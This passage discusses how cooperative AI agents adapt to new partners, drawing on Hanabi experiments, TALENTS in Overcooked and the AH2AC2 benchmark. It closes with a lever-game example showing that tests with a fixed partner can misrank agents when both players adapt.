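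Nekoei and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with five fixed partners, and the agents needed millions of games to adapt. Off-Belief Learning, which plays very well with partners trained the same way, often adapted no faster than independent Q-learning, a basic method that treats the partner as part of the environment. With the most varied partners, both methods started at about the same score. Independent Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, but Off-Belief Learning had overtaken it by 200,000.

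No person would play 20,000 games. But the experiment probably makes adaptation look harder than it is, because all the agents had to learn by retraining their networks and none was designed to adapt quickly. By contrast, TALENTS adjusts to its partner within a single game of Overcooked.

In AH2AC2, entrants adapt mostly in advance, by learning from the open games. If the organisers published the average for each hundred of its 1,000 games, readers could also see whether an agent improves during the run. Bard and colleagues also mention reporting an agent's average over its first ten games with an unfamiliar team. With 100 partners and a memory reset between partners, that would also take 1,000 games, and it would reduce the error from having too few partners.

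Neither Nekoei and colleagues' test nor AH2AC2 shows what happens when both players adapt. Nekoei and colleagues keep their partners fixed, which they consider reasonable for a few games, and leave learning partners to future work. The AH2AC2 proxies don't remember earlier games, whereas a person would remember that the agent misread a hint and might avoid that kind of hint from then on.

For example, suppose two players in the lever game start on different levers and play ten rounds, and each can see what the other pulled. One agent always switches to its partner's last lever. With a partner that never moves, it misses the first round and scores 9 points. A more hesitant agent switches only half the time when they disagree, and averages about 8. A test with a fixed partner would therefore rank the first agent higher. But if the partner also always switches, the first agent and its partner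 will swap levers every round and score 0, while the hesitant agent will still average about 8.
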